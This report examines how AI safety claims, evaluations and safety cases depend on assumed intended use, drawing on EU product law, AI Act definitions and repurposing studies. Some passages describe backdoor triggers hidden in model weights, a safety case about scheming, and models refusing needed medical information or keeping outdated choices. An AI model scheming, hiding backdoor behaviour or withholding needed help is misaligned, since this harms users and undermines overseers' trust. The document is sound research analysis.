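# Intended use as an assumption in AI safety methods

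## What "intended use" means and how AI safety came to rely on it

A product's intended use is its maker's statement of what the product is for, who should use it and under what conditions. Engineers and regulators judge safety against such statements. For example, whether a ladder is safe depends on the load, the ground and the person climbing. AI developers adopted this practice, and most claims that an AI system is safe, when read closely, mean that it is safe for certain uses, by certain people, in certain settings.

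Suppose a company builds a homework tutor on a language model that answers chemistry questions, and sells the tutor to a school. A fifteen-year-old asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the model names the combinations and explains what gas they give off. This is a good answer, and one a chemistry teacher would give. Someone who wants to poison a flatmate can ask the same model the same question and get the same answer. If the company tested its tutor before selling it, it probably checked whether the explanations were correct and suited the age group. To learn how much the answer helped a poisoner, beyond what a library would have offered, the company would have had to anticipate that use and run different tests on different questions.

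### Intended use in product safety

European Union machinery law defines intended use as the use of a machine "in accordance with the information provided in the instructions for use". It separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions do not intend "but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a bench saw's instructions may tell the operator to switch off before clearing a jam, but the maker must also design for the operators who will predictably clear it with the blade turning. The maker therefore decides what the intended use is, but cannot use that definition to exclude every ordinary accident.

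The statement of intended use matters because the later steps of the risk assessment depend on it. The manufacturer first determines the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and any foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards within those limits, estimates how severe and how probable the injuries are, and decides which risks need reducing. It reduces them by redesign where possible, by guards where not, and by warnings for whatever risk remains. This process leaves out any hazard that arises only outside the limits. Most of the law's detailed requirements have a similar restriction, binding the manufacturer only where the hazard exists under conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations.

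A product's stated use also determines which tests it must pass. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders lay in the ground for drainage and reinforcement. Fabric sold for roads must meet the European standard EN 15382, while fabric sold for dams must meet EN 13361. For diagnostic medical devices, European law defines performance itself as the device's ability to achieve its intended purpose "as claimed by the manufacturer", so a pregnancy test that misses a tumour has not underperformed. Boine and Rolnick also describe a French case in which a court cancelled the sale of a pony because it stood two centimetres taller than advertised. Most buyers would not have minded the extra height, but this one wanted the pony for competitions with a height limit.

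The poisoner does not fit this scheme well. Machinery law deals mostly with careless, tired or untrained people. Where it addresses malice, it deals chiefly with tampering by outsiders, requiring control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". An owner who deliberately uses a sound machine to hurt somebody is largely a matter for the criminal courts. A chatbot developer cannot rely on that division as easily, because with millions of users, it is highly predictable that a few will cause harm deliberately.

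### The operational design domain

Automated driving has the strictest version of the idea. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, including the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given [automated driving system] is specifically designed to function".

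In June 2023, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Mercedes-Benz to sell cars with Drive Pilot, a system that drives without the driver's active control but can prompt the driver to take over. The permit covered designated highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour. It excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Drive Pilot might have worked well at 50 miles per hour or at dusk, but the permit did not cover those conditions.

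California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules tie the required evidence to the intended domain at every step. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker of an ordinary automated car must drive at least 50,000 test miles throughout that domain before applying to deploy it. The maker must also certify that the cars are designed to be "incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" anywhere else, and describe how a car will react if it ends up outside the domain, for instance by stopping somewhere safe. To add a new type of road, a new area or different hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the maker must apply again with an updated safety case and, for most cars, another 25,000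 test miles. It may not deploy the change until the department approves it.

Other regulators have settled on much the same arrangement. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A few months earlier, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, described a draft that would require manufacturers to define the domain and show in a safety case that they had validated the system for that intended scope.

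This works because a car can measure speed, road type, daylight and rain, and its maker can build it to stop or hand over control when a reading goes out of range. An AI chemistry tutor has no equivalent way to measure whether a user intends to poison someone.

### How the idea entered AI

The model card, a one- or two-page record that developers publish with a trained model, was one early way the idea of intended use entered machine learning. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), after researchers had found that commercial face recognition and other systems failed for particular groups of people. In some cases, the failures were found only after the systems were in use. Their template has an "Intended Use" section with fields for primary uses, primary users and "out-of-scope use cases". They modelled the last field on warning labels for food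 and toys. The intended use guides much of the rest of the card, including which metrics the developer chooses and which groups' results the developer compares.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a smile detector. The card lists cartoon effects, descriptions for blind people and finding smiling photos as its uses, and marks it "not suitable for emotion detection". Annotators had recorded whether a face looked as if it was smiling and had no way to record how the person felt, so the error rates on the card, roughly 4 to 14 per cent, measure how often the detector disagreed with them about appearance. Even if those rates were accurate, an employer who ran the detector on job interviews to find cheerful applicants could not use them to judge how well it detected mood.

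Mitchell and colleagues wanted testing to go beyond the stated use. For a model that will serve a workplace where people are fairly similar, they suggest a second test set of people who may be harder for it, such as children and the elderly. But they let developers define the use as broadly or narrowly as they like, and they concede that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

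*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) reports that some later cards use the out-of-scope field to rule out factual statements about people, safety-critical systems or production use altogether. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, lists as out of scope "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", which leaves the safety assessment to whoever adopts the model. *Building Trust* (2024) recommends a further statement of scope, so that people who report hazards know in advance what the developer will not fix. One sample entry reads "prompt injections are out of scope". A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a model's input to override its instructions. Such statements are candid and adopters can plan around them, but they also mean that the same flaw counts as a defect in one model and not in another, depending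 on what each developer wrote.

The European Union put the idea into AI law with the AI Act of 2024, which grew out of product safety law. The Act's definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Intended purpose is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use, where "provider" means the developer of a model or system. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from this purpose but could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

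The definitions clearly resemble those in machinery law, with two important changes. Sales material and technical documentation count as evidence of purpose along with the instructions, so a provider cannot easily use the manual to disclaim a use it advertises. The definitions also include other AI systems, as well as people, as a source of misuse. As with diagnostic devices, performance means the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

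Under the Act, a system's purpose helps determine whether it counts as high-risk and therefore who owes which duties. The Act also defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, so the smile detector could become one if somebody offered it for reading moods, even with its parameters unchanged. Boine and Rolnick quote a clause from the 2021 draft that tied testing to purpose too, under which tests "do not need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". When lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, they left the definitions of intended purpose and misuse unchanged. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, has a new line on safety components that also depends on intended purpose.

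The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the Act's definition of misuse relies on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines the intention. (In this report, a deployer is a person or company that builds a product or service on someone else's model.) Taken literally, the Act's definition of intended purpose answers the question, since it names the provider. That helps less when one company trains a model and another builds an AI tutor on it, because the second company can also be a provider, which Article 3 calls a "downstream provider".

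### A product with no use in particular

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and others can build it into many products. The AI Act defines it by ability, as a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the developer brings it to market. The definition doesn't depend on what the developer intended, because neither stage of training determines who will use the model or for what. In the first stage, developers train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous and varied collection of it, and the resulting model can translate, write code and explain chemistry. In the second, safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as specified.

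Others settle that later, in several ways. The homework company can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before a user's first message, such as to keep to the syllabus, write for fifteen-year-olds and not do the exercise for the pupil. This doesn't change the underlying model. The company can also connect tools, such as web search, a program that runs code or access to a school's records, which let the model act as well as answer. People usually call a model an agent when it works through a task with such tools largely on its own. The European Commission considers that the Act's existing definitions cover agents.

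In fine-tuning, the company trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps a few thousand marked homework answers. This changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, and the company has to test how far it also disturbs the safety training. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it as they please. The developer may never learn who has done so and cannot take the copies back. Any of these steps can amount to repurposing, which means using a model for a purpose or in a setting that nobody tested it for.

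Developers base their safety claims about such models on a handful of methods. An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, using a set of test tasks and a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems attack a model to find harmful behaviour before real attackers do. A model specification is the developer's written account of how the model should behave. A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Somebody has to choose the test tasks, imagine the attackers and describe the setting, and a bench saw's maker would base all of those choices on what the saw is for.

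Boine and Rolnick argue that lawmakers addressed this problem late in the legislative process. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that in their view had no intended purpose, in June 2020. Ten months later, the Commission published a draft AI Act built around intended purposes. Lawmakers started adding provisions for general-purpose systems only after ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, and Boine and Rolnick compare the result to a square peg in a round hole. They were writing about drafts, and the final Act does set obligations for general-purpose models, including evaluations and serious-incident reporting for models that pose systemic risks.

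A developer could define its model's intended use as any lawful task that someone finds helpful. That is a fair description of how companies sell these products, but it is of little use for safety work because nobody can list all the hazards of every lawful task. It also weakens the idea of misuse, since so few uses fall outside the definition. A deployer can do better by naming a narrow use, such as chemistry homework for one school, and testing for that. However, someone planning a poisoning can still reach the same model through another product.

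Documentation has adjusted to general-purpose models. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the field for primary intended uses and asks the developer to state whether the model suits specific tasks or was "built as a general-purpose tool". Either answer completes the field, but the second leaves a tester to work out which hazards to look for and which users to consider.

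## Write down the use that a safety claim assumes

A tester can start by rewriting "Model M is safe" as "M, configured as K, is acceptably safe for users U doing task T under oversight O", and then specify what each letter stands for. M is the exact version of the model. K is everything around the model, including the system prompt, filters, tools, stored memory and the software that passes text in and out. U is the people who use the system, T is what they use it for, and O is whoever watches the system, checks its output or can switch it off.

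For the homework tutor, the safety claim might read: "The June version of the model, with the tutor's system prompt and no tools, is acceptably safe for fifteen-year-olds at one school who ask about chemistry homework, while a teacher reads a sample of the chats each week." People can argue with a claim this specific. A parent may think a weekly sample is too small, and a teacher may know that younger siblings use the same accounts.

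The word "acceptably" also needs a definition. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Someone therefore has to specify how much of which harm is tolerable.

People who write safety cases already work roughly this way. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, want developers to write conditional claims that state the context, the limits of control and the assumptions about what the system can do. Without such conditions, "M is safe" can mean that M is safe in every configuration, for every user and task, or only that M was safe in the combination of configuration, user and task that somebody tested. A single unsafe combination refutes the broader claim.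 Test results usually support only the narrower one, but readers can easily take them to support the broader one.

Even careful safety claims leave terms undefined. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found it unusually explicit for the field, but they could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The claim covered "internal deployment", but the developer did not specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight, or whether the phrase included all of Google's roughly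 185,000 employees. The case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

The blanks affected the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that an AI would need to be as stealthy as a top human expert to do severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines though nobody was hiding anything. The damage came from access to a privileged channel and from failed checks, which belong under K and O.

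### Three questions

Anyone can put the same three questions to an evaluation, a red-teaming exercise, a model specification, a usage policy or a safety case.

- Which use does it assume?
- Does anyone state that use?
- What keeps the model within it?

Every method assumes some use, even if its developers didn't think about it. A test that sends a thousand English questions to a bare model assumes English-speaking users and no tools. The second question can be answered by reading the documents, and the answer can be "partly", as the DeepMind case shows.

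The third is often the hardest. A language model's deployer has weaker means than the maker of a self-driving car. It can limit what a tool may do, filter requests, check identities or add a clause to a contract. A prohibition does little unless somebody enforces it. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that carmakers must account for failures arising from "ordinary abuse", even where the contract forbids it. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), filters typically infer the user's situation from the text of the request, which an adversary can make up. The paper proposes checking something harder to fake, such as which institution the user belongs to.

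### Four kinds of repurposing

Sometimes only the user or the purpose changes. The poisoner who types a pupil's question into the homework tutor changes U and T but no settings, so the company may never notice. The change need not involve malice. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop gave the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

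*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a safety rating can depend on who the user is. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money, and had another model rate the answers' safety from 1 to 7. When the judge knew nothing about the user, it rated the answers about 5, or "safe". When it also read a profile of a highly vulnerable user, with several problems such as debt, isolation or chronic illness, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, the answers scored 5 to 6. The gap did not close even when the question included up to five facts about the user. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

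A deployer can also change the configuration, K, by writing a new system prompt, connecting tools or putting different software around the model. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that deployment connects an agent to real tools, sessions, permissions and users, and that the choice of these can account for much of the risk. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps or calls. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

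Some individual results changed much more than the averages. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold cut Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold often dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, which partly changed what the test measured, so these results don't show that the models' characters changed. But a deployer with only the direct scores could not have predicted either result, and Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration.

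Fine-tuning alters M itself by changing its weights, and it can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it to. The company that hosts the model can also change the weights in an update, possibly without telling the deployer. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification.

Finally, a model can get a new controller through resale, copying, theft or download. This changes O first. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log requests and suspend accounts, but it can do neither with a downloaded copy. The new controller can then also change the configuration or the weights, so several slots in a claim that was true on the developer's servers may no longer be accurate.

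### A chat assistant goes to work in a clinic

Suppose a developer tests a model as an English-language chat assistant for the public. The model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and passes a written medical exam. Red-teamers spend two weeks attacking the chat app, and specialists conclude that the model gives little help with biological weapons. A software company then rents access to the same model and builds a medicine-dosing helper for a clinic in Lisbon. When a nurse names a drug in Portuguese, the helper reads the patient's age, weight and kidney results, looks up the drug in a reference work and proposes a dose, which the nurse accepts or corrects.

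| Slot | When tested | In the clinic | Does the earlier evidence still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | One version, as released | The same version, until the developer updates it | Yes, while the version stays the same |
| Configuration (K) | Chat app without tools | New system prompt, patient records, drug reference | Only as a guide to what to retest |
| Users (U) | Adult members of the public | Nurses, acting for patients who never see the helper | Very little |
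| Task (T) | General questions in English | Doses for particular patients, in Portuguese | The exam result is a weak hint |
| Oversight (O) | Developer watches for abuse | Nurse checks each dose | No |

The findings about the model itself are the most likely to still hold. Its weights have not changed, so it has the same knowledge of pharmacology as before. The biological weapons result mostly still applies too, though a new tool can add abilities that the specialists never saw. Evidence of a flaw carries over more reliably than evidence of safety. If the red-teamers found a trick that defeats the safety training, the software company should assume that the trick still works. If they found none in the chat app, that is weak evidence that none would work on a helper that also reads records and reference works.

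Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, can make a model less safe even though it provides a trusted source to rely on. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the questions without the passages and 9.2 per cent with them. The rate was still 7.9 per cent when the passages were harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent with harmless passages. In one case, a model turned a document about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. The researchers suspect that the safety training included nothing like an instruction to summarise sources.

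In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled which documents each of five models saw. All five gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their usual rate or below it, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed above its own. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe with relevant ones. The software company therefore can't rely on the 98 per cent refusal rate, or even on a ranking of models by refusal rate. Neither study measured wrong doses, which are the clinic's main hazard.

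The change of users matters because models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. In Gringras's *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harm from omissions in medical advice, the same model gives a doctor a schedule for tapering off a drug but refuses to give it to a patient. When the needed step was among those most likely to conflict with safety training, models included it 13.1 percentage points less often for laypeople than for physicians. A system prompt saying that the user is a nurse may therefore make the helper more useful. But if the clinic later opens the same helper to patients, they will get answers meant for nurses.

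The new task also changes what counts as a failure. In the chat app, declining to name a dose counted as caution, but a dosing helper that declines has failed, and the nurse may not know why. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that the same generic refusal can come from missing knowledge, safety training or a filter that removed the answer. Ordinary scoring may not reveal the problem. In 86.6 per cent of the answers where *IatroBench*'s structured protocol found some harm from omission, its main automated judge found none. The exam tested whether the model knew about drugs, but not whether the helper puts the decimal point in the right place for a child who weighs 14 kilograms and has poor kidney function.

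The developer's monitoring can't do much to catch a wrong dose for a real patient, because it looks like normal use. The nurse is a new safeguard and could be a good one, but none of the earlier tests involved a nurse. The company could test this safeguard by planting wrong doses in a trial and counting how many the nurses catch. It would need that figure for the clinic's own safety case.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

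So much of the evidence stops applying when the model moves to the clinic that it is fair to ask whether "safe" describes a model at all. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, it does not. They think a safety question is meaningful only once a context has been specified. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents.

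Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer who wanted the model to refuse all phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write emails, including ordinary marketing. They would rather rely on email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work no matter who wrote the message.

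They make a similar argument about biology. Information about making pathogens is already online, they say, and the hard parts are getting materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of giving no help. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they consider giving the model more context about its users, but object that this would give it personal data that attackers could steal.

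Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. One reason to intervene on the model is that a measure taken in training can affect many later uses. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports that some people also argue that certain outputs are harmful in themselves and that the developer can prevent them most efficiently, though it describes many of the criticisms of this approach as compelling.

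A rough calculation helps to compare the two positions. Suppose a model can't tell good users from bad ones, so it must answer or refuse every request of a given type. Refusing is worthwhile when

p × h > (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of requests that come from people who would do harm, h is the average harm that refusing such a person prevents, and b is the average benefit that refusing anyone else destroys.

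If one in a thousand requests for a persuasive business email comes from a fraudster, refusing them all is justified only if the harm prevented per fraudster is at least 999 times the benefit each honest user loses. It won't be, because fraudsters can write their own emails. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this case, and O'Keefe could agree with them without changing his position. But the result depends on the model seeing only the email. If a fraudster asks a single agent to pick the victim, write the message and take over the account, the model has much more evidence of fraud, unless the fraudster splits the work into separate requests.

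Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to request sexual images of children, so b is close to zero and the developer should train the model to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor list this as an exception to their own rule. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another, until a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured agreed. They now treat these images as an example of the rule, but add that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade for many developers. That trade rests on the same calculation, except that refusing burdens legitimate users moderately rather than negligibly.

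The biology argument is harder to settle. Very few people who ask about pathogens are terrorists, but h could be enormous, so a refusal might be worthwhile even if nearly everyone it affects is honest. The size of h depends on how much the model adds to what a terrorist could find and do without it, which can change as models improve. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a more recent essay for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers. They still want most of the defence to come later, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their 2024 argument also requires certainty. A developer can accept less than that and refuse only the requests closest to a weapon, such as how to make a particular virus spread more easily, while still answering questions about cell culture. A patient attacker could get around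 this, but it would hinder biologists very little.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where one can judge whether something is safe, and O'Keefe asks where one can usefully act. A developer can train a model to refuse a request, but it needs facts about the world outside the model to know whether the refusal is useful. Singhal makes a related distinction with a gun locked in a safe. The gun is secure, but whether a society is safe from guns depends on its laws, training and norms. The two sides still disagree about how much protection should come from the model and how much from outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

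Inability is the best candidate for safety as a property of the model. If a model can't help with some harm under any configuration, the safety claim about that harm holds for every K, U, T and O. But a test can establish inability only for the tools and prompting the testers tried, and someone who has the weights can train the model to do what it couldn't do before.

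## Evaluate a model whose uses are not known

The usual way of evaluating a model comes from narrower systems, where it works well. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank keeps 10,000 old loans out of the training data, runs the model on each one and compares the predictions with what the borrowers did.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes three properties that make such a test informative. The test has a clear target, since the bank built the model to predict defaults and knows who defaulted. It has a proper scope, because the model will only be used on loan applications, and the old ones are a fair sample of those. It is also reproducible, so another team with the same loans and measure will get the same error rate.

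Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models lose all three. The models are trained to predict text, which no customer needs done, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like the work people give the model. Nobody can list all the inputs the model will receive, so no test set covers them. Two teams can get different results from the same model because they prompt it, fine-tune it or connect it to other software in different ways. Gringras's scaffold experiments showed how much the software alone can change the results.

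Even a narrow system can meet conditions its tests didn't cover. A loan model that a bank tested on loans from boom years, for example, may do badly in a recession. But the bank will find out, because it records who defaults, while a developer whose model answers questions in thousands of products usually doesn't learn which answers were wrong.

### Risk depends on the mix of contexts

The problem of scope has a simple mathematical form. Divide everything people do with a model into contexts, such as "a parent asks for a child's medicine dose" or "a student asks for help with an essay". Let p be the share of real use that falls in a context, and f the share of cases in that context where the model fails. The overall failure rate is then

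risk = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

A test produces the same kind of sum, but with the shares of the test set, q, in place of the shares of real use. If the failure rates are the same in both, the test is wrong by

real risk − measured risk = (p₁ − q₁)f₁ + (p₂ − q₂)f₂ + … + (pₙ − qₙ)fₙ

Barring a coincidence, this is zero only if the test has the same mix of contexts as real use or the model fails equally often in every context. A general-purpose model almost never meets the second condition.

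Suppose that 1 in 10,000 prompts in a developer's test set asks for a child's medicine dose. The model gets these doses wrong 20 per cent of the time and makes no other mistakes. The measured risk is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 0.002 per cent. Then a company builds the same model, unchanged, into an app for parents, where 5 per cent of the questions are about doses. The risk in the app is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, which is 500 times the measured risk.

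The developer may not even find the 0.002 per cent. If it draws 5,000 test prompts at random, the chance that none of them is about a child's dose is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 per cent. The chance that the test includes no wrong dose is higher, about 90 per cent, because the model answers most dosing questions correctly. The developer would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including a dosing question, and about 150,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a wrong answer.

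Testing each context separately takes much less work. A tester who knows that parents will ask about doses can write 200 dosing questions, see about 40 wrong answers, and estimate the failure rate at 20 per cent, give or take 5 or 6 points. The app company can multiply that rate by its own share of dosing questions, which is 5 per cent, and a children's clinic can multiply it by 60 per cent. Developers should therefore publish failure rates for each context as well as an average, because a deployer can supply its own shares but can't recover the separate rates from the average. This works only for contexts that somebody thought of, and the deployer is often better placed than the developer to think of them.

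The formula also counts every failure equally, even though a wrong dose can kill a child and a wrong date in an essay only lowers a student's grade. A careful risk assessment would also multiply each term by the severity of the harm.

### What black-box testing can't settle

A black-box evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves several results about how wrong such an evaluator can be. It uses the formula above with two contexts. An unsafe model misbehaves on certain inputs, which Srivastava calls triggers, that are rare in the test and common in real use. On every other input, it gives exactly the same answers as a safe model.

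The main result concerns a tester who draws m prompts at random from the test set and has no sample of real use. Let ε be the share of triggers in the test and δ their share in real use, and let L be the amount by which the failure rate rises on triggers. However the tester turns the answers into an estimate of the real risk, for at least one of the two models the average error will be at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

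The last factor is the chance that the test contains no triggers. When that happens, the tester sees the same answers a safe model would give and can't tell the two models apart. In the dosing example, δ is 0.05, L is 0.2, ε is 0.0001 and m is 5,000, so the minimum error is about 0.15 percentage points, or 75 times the measured risk of 0.002 per cent. With 30,000 prompts, the minimum falls to about 0.01 points. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out testing, but it shows that no statistical method can make up for a test too small to reach the contexts that matter.

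Besides drawing prompts at random, real testers follow up odd answers and try variations. Srivastava has a second theorem for these adaptive testers, but its guarantee is weak. The proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so one answer gives no clue to the next trigger. Triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in the test, which means that with the numbers above, the guaranteed error is only 0.00025 percentage points. Real contexts also aren't scattered at random, so a tester who finds one wrong dose for a child can look for more by asking about other drugs and other children.

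A third theorem does combine rare triggers in testing with constant triggers in use, but it requires an adversary. It assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The model takes an input in two parts and misbehaves only when the first part is the function's output for the second. Whoever holds the key can make such inputs at will, while a tester without it has practically no chance of finding one. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the tester can compute the function forwards, since the tester could then make triggers too. The theorem describes a backdoor that somebody has hidden in a model's weights, which is a concern when the model comes from an untrusted source. It has little bearing on ordinary repurposing, where nobody is hiding the new use.

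Srivastava's own examples of the general problem are more ordinary. In one, a manufacturer tests a self-driving car with little snow and then sells it to someone in a snowy region.

Srivastava also analyses probes, tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of a trigger. A probe can work before the model has misbehaved. But the method for estimating risk with a probe still relies on samples from real use, so the tester still has to find out what people do with the model.

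### The same answer for a different user

The dosing example treats a wrong answer as wrong for everybody, but for much advice, whether an answer is a failure depends on who reads it. Kempermann and colleagues measured this directly and found that safety ratings of the same answers fell once the rater knew of a user's serious difficulties.

The researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and money and used language models to turn the requests for advice into general questions. People with a postgraduate degree and experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium or high vulnerability for each topic. The models under test answered the questions without seeing these profiles. OpenAI's o3 model rated each answer twice, once with a client's profile and once without, using otherwise nearly identical instructions. The ratings covered how likely and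 how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate warnings.

For clients of medium vulnerability, scores for the health answers fell by about one point and scores for the financial answers stayed roughly level. Showing the judge a profile doesn't by itself explain the drop, because the profiles of less vulnerable clients didn't lower the scores. But reading about a client's debts and illnesses might prompt the judge to look harder for harm and mark any answer down.

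For each topic, 100 regular users of language models ranked facts about the client by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked them by how much they matter for safe advice. Adding facts from either ranking to the question didn't fully close the gap, so a tester can't fix the problem just by writing more realistic prompts. A rater with no particular reader in mind in effect assumes an average one, but bad advice about debt is most likely to ruin readers who are not average.

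### The same scenario after the facts change

The situation can also change while the user and the task stay the same. A cautious agent that sees heavy disk activity on a company's file server might log it and wait for a technician, since a routine backup could explain it. But if the activity is malicious software encrypting the files, waiting is harmful. A test that covers only routine backups would reward the habit of waiting.

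Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 models for this kind of rigidity. They took 351 multiple-choice scenarios from PacifAIst, a safety benchmark about conflicts between an AI system's interests and human safety, and had a language model write an update to each that made a different option the best. They counted how often models that had first chosen correctly kept their choice after the update. For comparison, they did the same with 200 everyday questions from two common-sense benchmarks. Human reviewers checked 88 of the updates and judged that about 94 per cent changed the right answer.

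On average, the models stuck with the outdated choice in 32.4 per cent of the safety scenarios and 15.1 per cent of the everyday ones, a gap of 17.4 points before rounding. All 12 models were more rigid in the safety scenarios, but the gap ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-32B to 55.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 13.9 points. For four models, the gap was 11.9 points across 73 pairs of safety and other scenarios with the same format and about the same length.

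This was hard to predict from the original benchmark scores. In scenarios about dividing a scarce resource, every model scored above 90 per cent before the update, but the share of outdated choices afterwards ranged from 13.7 to 90 per cent. The models generally understood the new facts. When Choi and Kwon asked three of them what would happen if they took the outdated action, the models correctly predicted the harm in 85 per cent of the cases where they had stuck with that action.

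Some of this rigidity may be sensible, because an attacker trying to bypass a model's safety training could also claim that "the situation has changed, so the dangerous option is now the safe one". When Choi and Kwon told seven models that the updates were unverified, the average share of outdated choices rose from 25 to 44 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 17 to 78. Telling the models that the updates were verified lowered the average only to 22.5 per cent, so distrust doesn't fully explain the rigidity. But the figure of 32.4 per cent clearly depends on how the updates are presented, and it shouldn't be read as a fixed property of these models.

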